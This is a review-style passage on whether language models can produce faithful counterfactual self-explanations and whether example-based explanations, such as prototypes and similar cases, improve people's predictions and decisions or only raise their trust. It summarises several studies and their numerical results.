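Running the model again shows whether an edit is valid, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Nobody can try every possible change to a film review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only a few features, each limited to a fixed set of values. They built three datasets containing every combination of these values:

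- Income: the model receives a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations).
- House prices: the model receives a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicts whether it costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations).
- Heart disease: the model receives a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol and predicts whether they have the disease (1,936 combinations).

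The researchers wrote a short description of each combination and had the model classify every one. The answers completely map the model's decision boundary, so the researchers could look up the true nearest counterfactual for each case. This works whether or not the model is right about American house prices.

They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. For *p* numerical features,

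*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*zₖ* − *z′ₖ*| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 70B predicted a price above $1.5 million for a house of 8,000 square feet with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. Its counterfactual was a house of 2,000 square feet with one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The area can vary by 9,500 square feet, the bedrooms by four, and the bathrooms and floors by three each. The distance between the two houses is therefore the average of 6,000/9,500, 0/4, 2/3 and 1/3, or 0.41.

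Excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest real one. Suppose the nearest house the model would have put below $1.5 million was the same house with 5,000 square feet. That house is 0.08 away, so the excess distance would be 0.33. An excess of 0 means no closer counterfactual exists, and an excess near 1 means the edit spanned almost the whole dataset when a much smaller one would have worked.

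### Edits that go too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, the newest of which, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. For each case, they made an open request for revised data that would have led to the other answer. In a separate, minimal request, they asked for the smallest change that would do so and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The table gives the percentage of valid counterfactuals for the open request, then for the minimal one.

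| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5 / 50.0 | 100 / 14.8 | 100 / 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 15.2 | 100 / 10.3 | 100 / 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0 / 10.5 | 91.9 / 12.8 | 93.7 / 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5 / 10.3 | 77.5 / 21.4 | 91.3 / 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5 / 67.1 | 99.9 / 18.4 | 100 / 23.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 / 51.5 | 100 / 19.3 | 100 / 19.2 |
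| o3 | 100 / 49.6 | 100 / 40.3 | 100 / 31.8 |

With the open request, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, but most changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid counterfactuals every time, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. An example repeated for so many different queries is more like a prototype of an expensive house than a counterfactual. It shows that o3 classifies mansions as expensive, but doesn't explain why it put the original house below the threshold.

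When the models were asked for minimal changes, average validity on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. It was about 20% for house prices and 27% for heart disease. Most of the changes were now too small to alter the models' answers. These failures are more harmful to users than the excessive edits, because someone told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the model's prediction may act on it, when the prediction would have stayed the same.

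The valid counterfactuals were very close to the nearest possible ones. For o3, the average excess distance was at most about 0.02 on each dataset. But this average leaves out the invalid edits, so it can be low even if the model's edits don't depend on where its decision boundary is. For example, a model might classify houses only by area, with a threshold between 6,500 and 7,000 square feet, and always change the area by one step of 500. Only the houses at 6,500 and 7,000 would change class. These are two of the 20 possible sizes, so validity would be 10%, with an excess distance of zero. On house prices, Llama 3.3 70B had a validity of 10.3% and an excess distance of 0.01.

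That similarity doesn't show that Llama followed such a rule. A boundary that depends on all four features could also have many more houses within one step of it, so a fixed rule might do better than 10%. The complete maps would make it easy to calculate how well one-step edits do for each model, which would be a fairer baseline than zero.

A stricter measure counts only counterfactuals that are as close as possible. The models found these in 2.9% of cases with the open request and 14.9% with the minimal one. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model tested, had the best result, 31.5% on the income data. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. On house prices, however, o3's counterfactuals were valid almost twice as often as the next best model's, so ability may have helped there.

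The pattern did not depend much on the details of the test. With Llama 3.3 70B and house prices, the researchers tried 20 wordings of each request and three other distance measures, including the one Wachter and colleagues recommend. No combination gave counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. With each of the other distance measures, the model produced valid edits only 12% to 13% of the time when asked for minimal ones.

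### What the models seem to lack

The models might write invalid counterfactuals because they have no stable decision boundary. To test this, Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, with some randomness in its answers. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the originally invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 wordings. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures, at least for this model and dataset.

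Another possibility is that the models cannot calculate the distance. In 1,000 trials, each model had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The four models not trained for long reasoning were right in 58% to 72% of trials, and the three reasoning models in 98.7% to 100%. Poor arithmetic may therefore have contributed to some models' failures, but it can't explain o3's. However, this test is easier than the real task because randomly chosen houses usually differ more than the candidates near a boundary.

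That leaves self-prediction, the ability to work out how one would answer a different input. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces for house prices and found no explicit attempt at it. The traces instead contained reasoning about the housing market, for example that extra bathrooms usually raise the price. This kind of knowledge is enough to choose an obviously cheap house, but not to find the point at which the model's own answer changes.

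Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose a change, predict its own answer to the changed input, adjust the change accordingly, and go through at least five candidates before choosing one. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model predicted that removing 500 square feet from a 10,000-square-foot house would be enough to change its answer, because area is an important factor. They noticed that such predictions were often wrong, but did not measure how often.

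A valid but excessive edit can still serve as a starting point if the user undoes its changes one at a time, as in the previous section. The final explanation then depends on the model's actual answers, not on its ability to predict them.

### Why larger models did better on text

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested four models from the Llama 3 family and six from Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024, on long film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model had to decide whether one follows from the other. The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals for a plain request and for one that had the model first list the words responsible for its answer. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

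| Model | Reviews, plain request | Reviews, words listed first | Sentence pairs, plain request | Sentence pairs, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 71.9 |
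| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

Across all models, tasks and types of request, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures validity.

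Most of the improvement occurred among the smaller models. At the average rate, going from 32 to 72 billion parameters would have added about 14 points, but with the plain request it added 2 points for reviews and subtracted 1 for sentence pairs. Scores above 90% had little room to rise. Mayne and colleagues' smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so their study mostly covers the range in which size made little difference here too. The lowest scores may be weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a very small model can fail by not following the instructions or by giving nearly every text the same label.

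The tasks also require different information. A model can make a negative review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which would change almost any competent classifier's answer. Finding a house just below $1.5 million requires information about where the model's own threshold lies, which can't be determined from general knowledge of English or house prices.

The two studies also define "minimal" differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of the text that stayed the same. They used edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Replacing one word is a small edit by this measure, but it can move the model's score far past the boundary. With numerical features, a small edit normally adds only a little evidence. A model can therefore make few changes to a text and still overshoot, as o3 did with its mansions.

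Their measure cannot detect this overshooting because it compares the edit with the original text, not with the nearest counterfactual. With the plain request, Llama 70B's edited reviews scored 0.88 out of 1 for closeness to the original. In a 500-word review, this could mean about 60 changed words, when changing a few of them might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for the smallest possible edit.

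The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The larger models could write text that clearly belonged to the other class, while the models in the tabular study had trouble finding a boundary. Giving each model's counterfactuals to the other models would test whether the text edits involve any self-knowledge. If Llama's edits changed Qwen's answers as often as Llama's own, the edits would reveal no more about Llama than the brain scans made without a classifier revealed about the tumour classifier. Kalyvas and colleagues do not report this comparison.

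Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on six datasets and found further evidence that the task matters. Validity was very low on maths problems, where changing a suggestive word doesn't help because the model has to work out which numbers would produce a particular new answer. The advantage of size was also less consistent. The larger model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons with a smaller one.

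### When an edit matches human reasons

Kalyvas and colleagues used texts in which people had marked the passages they considered evidence for the correct label. The researchers calculated the share of each model's edits that fell inside these passages. If a model changes ten words and six are in marked passages, it scores 0.6. Larger models generally scored higher. For film reviews, the score averaged over the types of request rose from 0.33 for Llama 1B to 0.50 for Llama 70B.

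Listing the important words first gave the highest score and the edits closest to the original, each in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This made the explanations look better but did not consistently make them more valid. On average, counterfactuals were valid in 65% of cases when the first classification and the request for an edit were in one conversation, 63% when the model listed words first, and 62% with the plain request.

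Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing words lowers faithfulness. On average, it did so compared with the single conversation, but not compared with the plain request. The losses were clearest in the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, where validity fell on both tasks. For Qwen 32B's film reviews, similarity to the originals rose from 0.74 to 0.90, while validity fell from 92% to 82%. This resembles the trade-off in the tabular data, since a model allowed to change fewer words has fewer chances to change its answer. But the smaller Llama 8B improved on both measures for reviews, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

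Human agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness here, as it was with the experts who judged the invoices. If a model relied on a reviewer's name, a faithful edit would change the name and score zero on human agreement.

### Training models to write better counterfactuals

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting their own answers because ordinary training rewards them for predicting text and solving problems, but never for saying how they would answer a question in another conversation. Training them on explanations is difficult, however, because nobody has a collection of correct ones. The right explanation depends on the model and may change as the model learns.

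In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built approximate explanations from the model's own behaviour. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", they hid one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. If hiding "hate" lowered the probability of "negative" the most, they had the model suggest a replacement, such as "love", that would favour the second most likely answer. They used the resulting sentence as a training example.

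For the sentiment of short social media posts, these examples changed the answer of Tulu 2 7B, a 2023 model, only 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the counterfactuals the model wrote before training. Training on the examples still helped in most cases. The table gives the percentage of one-word counterfactuals that changed the model's answer before and after training.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
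|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 59.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | 7.6 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| Topic of a news item | 8.7 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 41.7 |

Training the models on the correct labels instead did not produce these gains, so practice at the classification task alone cannot explain them. But the percentages exclude edits that broke the rules, for example by changing more than one word. If training changed which cases were counted, part of the gain could come from that.

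Counterfactual training on one task also carried over poorly to the others. When the models could change any number of words in the posts, validity rose from 34.5% to 49.7% for the 13B model but fell slightly for the 7B model.

Doi and colleagues also trained the models on two simpler kinds of self-explanation, naming the most important word and blanking it out. Both test whether removing a word changes the answer, without requiring the model to choose a replacement. Naming words carried over to new tasks more reliably than writing counterfactuals did. On the posts, models trained only to name the important word also wrote more valid counterfactuals, which suggests that finding the right word is part of what makes writing counterfactuals difficult.

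### Training models to report what changed their answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, worked with explanations in ordinary prose. The researchers changed the input themselves, and the model only had to report whether the change mattered. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that the motive was to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

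Each model's score is the correlation between whether the added word changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned the word. Suppose the added word changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the model mentions the word in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. The score counts as zero if the model always or never mentions the word.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Some self-prediction of the kind DeepSeek-R1 did not attempt in the tabular study therefore seems trainable. However, the improvement mostly did not carry over to other datasets, and the models may have learned which words tend to change answers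 in general. Training a different model to predict the same decisions would help to distinguish this from self-prediction.

Even when the models could detect an influential word, they tended not to mention it in their explanations. Cheah and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned the word if it had changed the answer and omitted it if it had not. For added words, this brought the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The effect of this training carried over to new datasets better than that of the yes-or-no training, but it carried over only weakly to another kind of change, a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and only for Llama.

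Before training, the researchers recorded which words influenced the model's decisions. This is a weakness because training can change those decisions, and the model may then be rewarded for mentioning a word that no longer matters. Cheah and colleagues point this out, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores used the original decisions or the trained model's new ones. If they used the original ones, a high score would not show that the trained model explains its current decisions well.

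Recognising the effect of a given change is also easier than finding the smallest change that would have an effect. Neither training study measured whether its models came closer to their own decision boundaries. The tabular test could measure this directly, and repeating it on newer models takes little compute, since the largest of the three datasets needs only 1,936 classifications and 1,936 edits for each type of request.

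## What people learn from the examples

Most of the tests described so far involve no users, but an example only explains a decision if somebody learns something from it. Experiments with people measure four different outcomes:

- Liking: does the user find the explanation clear, satisfying or convincing?
- Trust: does the user believe that the model is capable, or that its answer is right?
- Prediction: can the user say what the model will do with another input?
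- Decisions: does the user decide better with the explanation than with the model's answer alone?

Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. This finding concerns only users' liking and trust, which are opinions, and not whether their predictions and decisions are correct. A doctor may find a similar lesion convincing and trust the diagnosis more, yet be unable to notice when the classifier is wrong.

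When testing whether an explanation helps people make decisions, the right comparison group is people who see the model's answer but no explanation. An accurate model's answer is useful advice in itself, so if the comparison were with unaided people, benefits that come from the answer would look like benefits of the explanation.

### Opinions about the explanation and the model

QuickDraw is an online game in which people draw something and a neural network tries to recognise it. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed 1,150 players two kinds of example from the network's training data. Normative examples came from the class the player was trying to draw. Comparative examples were similar drawings from other classes. If the network failed to recognise a player's cat, the normative examples would be other people's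 drawings of cats, and the comparative examples might be dogs or rabbits that resembled the player's drawing.

When the network failed to recognize a drawing, players who received normative examples felt that they understood it better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. These results show whether players felt they understood and trusted the network, not whether they could predict its next guess. A dozen good drawings of cats show a player what the network expected, but a drawing of a rabbit that looks like the player's failed cat may reveal more about the mistake.

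Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared generated counterfactuals with heat maps in *GANterfactual*, using a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They argue that counterfactual images suit medicine because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure. A heat map can mark part of a lung, but it can't show how the tissue there would have to look for the classifier to call it healthy. Counterfactuals did better than two kinds of heat map in a user study with people who were not medical experts. Participants were more satisfied, trusted the classifier more and had more accurate mental models of it, which is close to a measure of how well they could predict its answers. Because the study compared explanations only with each other, it doesn't show how much counterfactuals added to seeing the classifier's answer alone.

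Studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust have had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, reports that among seven medical imaging studies, four found more trust with explanations, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of these studies, about 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, and a questionnaire about trust cannot establish whether it is.

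### Can prototypes help people spot mistakes?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The researchers recruited 950 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. The studies covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with two methods that produce heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. The researchers used photographs from CUB, the bird dataset, because few people can identify its 200 species without help. They also hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

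In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the classifier identified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right species picked from four (%) |
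|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since people believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 photographs. At the rates in the table, a user would believe about 59 of the correct predictions and 11 of the wrong ones, so about 85% of the predictions they believed would be correct, only slightly more than the 80% for all predictions. They would judge about 68 of the 100 predictions correctly, whereas someone who believed every prediction would judge 80 correctly.

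ProtoPNet looks better on the distinction task, but the task reveals little about whether people can spot the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier is right, a participant can find the right species just by picking the explanation that looks like the strongest match. On photographs the classifier got wrong, participants' success rate fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs.

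Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. The correlation between these ratings and ProtoTree's own similarity scores was only 0.06, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. This supports the concern that a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments, even for ordinary photographs that were not altered to cause a mismatch. Participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so confusion about decision trees does not seem to explain ProtoTree's poor results.

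The study simplified both prototype networks. ProtoPNet's participants did not see the numerical scores, and ProtoTree's participants made only the last two of up to ten decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and grouping the prototypes by class depart from how such networks classify an image. It also says that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts such as similarity are unreliable. Showing the scores might have helped, but Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail because participants in pilot studies found it hard to follow.

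The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the species' names were hidden. The results therefore show how well people did compared with guessing, not whether explanations improved their decisions.

Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would use it for low-risk tasks, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and 3.5 once they learned their scores.

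### Exemplars and counter-exemplars for skin lesions

The user study of ABELE, which generates examples from an autoencoder's latent space, produced a clearer case of misplaced trust. Metta and colleagues recruited 156 people, some with medical training, for an online survey of ten questions. Each question had four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled skin lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
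2. They saw another lesion with the classifier's diagnosis, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. They saw examples for that lesion and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the examples had helped and how far they trusted them.

Participants chose the right diagnosis 82% of the time in the first part, where guessing would give 50%. Those specialised in medicine or dermatology reached 91%, and those without medical knowledge 79%. Nobody did the task without examples, so the study cannot show how much the examples helped. Participants could also have matched the lesion to the more similar pair of pictures, which requires little understanding of the disease or the classifier.

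The second and third parts compare confidence with and without examples. Average confidence rose from 67.7 without examples to 77.1 with them. The 2021 report describes a significant increase on every question but one, whereas *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, a later article about the same survey, lists two exceptions. No group gave a second rating without seeing examples, so some of the increase could come from looking at the lesion again.

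For the sixth question, the researchers deliberately used a lesion that the classifier had misdiagnosed, the only one in the survey, with examples that supported the wrong diagnosis. Participants did not know this, but they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. Before they saw the examples, their confidence was 53.1, the lowest for any question. The examples then raised their confidence in the wrong diagnosis by 21.95%, the largest increase in the survey.

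One image is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Confidence also had more room to rise because it started so low. But the result is unsurprising, because ABELE's exemplars support the classifier's diagnosis even when it is wrong.

Medical experts' average confidence was 78.0 for the first five questions, 56.2 for the sixth and 64.0 for the last four. Metta and colleagues conclude that wrong advice made experts trust the classifier less afterwards. That is plausible, but the last four lesions may have been harder, and ruling this out would have required showing participants the questions in different orders. Both experts and non-experts found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars, perhaps because a counter-exemplar rules out only one alternative when there are eight possible diagnoses.

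### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with predictions alone. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They worked first without help, then with the model's estimates, and finally with both its estimates and its explanations, with at least a day between stages. Sonographers normally determine gestational age by measuring the head, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar to them.

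The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to choose among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, instead of 42%. This made the explanations much more complete than a typical list of ProtoPNet's best matches.

| | No model | Predictions | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
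| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Seeing the predictions reduced the clinicians' average error by 7.8 days. Adding the explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. The study had only ten clinicians, so this result does not rule out a benefit. The changes reported for each clinician give a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, because the explanations always came last.

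Confidence rose slightly but significantly at both steps, while trust and reliance did not change significantly when explanations appeared. Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and measure reliance partly with the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far a clinician moves toward the model's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. If a clinician first estimates 150 days, the model predicts 170 and the clinician changes the answer to 163, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations.

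The clinicians would have been justified in relying on the model more, since its average error was 9.4 days, lower than theirs with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and does not otherwise. By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of the images with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, which was again not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians wrongly ignored the model more than twice as often as they wrongly followed it.

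The effect of the explanations varied widely among the clinicians. Six made smaller errors with them and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from a 7.1-day reduction in error to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their trust and understanding. Another lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them. A third found the explanations very confusing because the highlighted boxes often seemed unrelated to the image.

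Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved, so people's opinions of the explanations matched their performance better than in HIVE. This finding is based on ten people who gave their opinions afterwards. Age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. The clinicians also became less willing to use such algorithms in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 over the study.

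Other explanations have increased trust compared with predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians' trust in the diagnoses rose by 17.52% when explanations named the features of a lesion and marked where they were. Dermatologists already describe lesions in these terms, but none of the clinicians in the ultrasound study had used heat maps to analyse images before. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this unfamiliarity made their explanations harder to use.

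Some evidence also suggests that examples can improve decisions more than other explanations do. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied 26 people working with text and tabular data. Explanations that showed which features mattered did not improve their decisions and made them rely too much on the AI. Examples led to better decisions than these explanations did, and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. The study was small and did not involve images, so the advantage may not carry over to scans or photographs.

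### Predicting what a model will do

A user who can predict a model's answers has learned something about it, even if this doesn't improve any decision. *I-CEE* (2023) aims to teach users to make such predictions by choosing training images to suit each user's expertise. In simulations, users taught with these images predicted an image classifier's decisions more accurately than users taught with images chosen by other methods.

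*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations help people predict its answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4), and a related question. They had to predict the robot's answer to the related question rather than give their own, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven related ones.

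The explanations were reasons written in ordinary prose, and the counterfactuals were related questions used only for the test. For example, a related question might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", or replace "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun one. Language models wrote some of these questions, and others came from fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding a relevant fact.

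Explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Hong and Roth also had two language model judges, one weaker and one stronger, make the same kind of prediction about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points with explanations, and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge already predicted well without them, so it had less to gain. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer was no more helpful than a justification written afterwards.

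The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions. When they added relevant facts to the related question, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time even without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The judges could also decline to predict for lack of information, so some of the gain may come from explanations leading them to answer more often.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model reached them. Suppose a model answers that Aristotle could not have used a laptop, and gives the explanation that laptops did not exist in ancient Greece. A reader can then predict its answer about Plato. That prediction would be right even if the model had answered from a memorised association between old names and "no". The explanation would lead to a wrong prediction only on a question where the two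 accounts give different answers, such as whether an ancient philosopher could have used an ancient tool. A prediction test therefore reveals more about faithfulness if it includes such questions.

### How examples can raise trust without improving judgement

An explanation helps people spot mistakes only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Many example-based methods make this unlikely because they search for examples that support whatever class the model predicted, and a large dataset or a good generator can nearly always provide a similar one.

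Suppose a skin-lesion classifier relies on a pink tint in the photograph and labels a malignant lesion "benign" because of it. The explanation shows a harmless mole with the same tint and a similar shape. A doctor notices the shape and accepts the diagnosis. The example is valid, since the classifier does label the mole benign, but it misleads the doctor about why the classifier treated the two lesions alike. If the doctor had known about the tint, they might have ignored the diagnosis.

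An invented example shows how this can affect trust and judgement differently. Of 100 diagnoses, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 56 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All diagnoses accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Diagnoses judged correctly | 68 | 68 |

With the examples, the doctor accepts eight more diagnoses, four correct and four wrong. This looks like greater trust, but the doctor judges no more diagnoses correctly than without them. If missing a cancer is worse than doubting a correct diagnosis, the examples have made the doctor's judgments worse overall.

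*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with a twin system, which retrieves similar training cases. In total, 349 people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits. When they saw similar cases, they rated misclassifications as more correct, although they still recognised them as errors. The cases did not have this effect on correct classifications. Rating an error as more correct can be reasonable, because similar cases sometimes help to explain it, as they did for the 6 misread as a 0. These participants could see that the network was wrong because they could read the digits themselves. People who cannot judge the input for themselves, like most people looking at skin lesions, have less protection against a persuasive example.

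Faithfulness alone would not solve the problem. ProtoPNet's matches are part of its computation, yet participants in HIVE believed most of its wrong predictions. A faithful example can also reduce trust by exposing a weakness, as the comparative drawings in QuickDraw may have done. Exposing a weakness could be the most useful thing an example does for a user deciding whether to rely on a model, but a study that measures success by increased trust would count it as a failure.

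Studies can avoid mistaking higher confidence for a benefit by including enough wrong predictions and reporting the results for them separately. In the ABELE survey, confidence rose just as readily on the sixth question, where the classifier was wrong, but the increase in average confidence looked like a benefit because the other nine diagnoses were correct.
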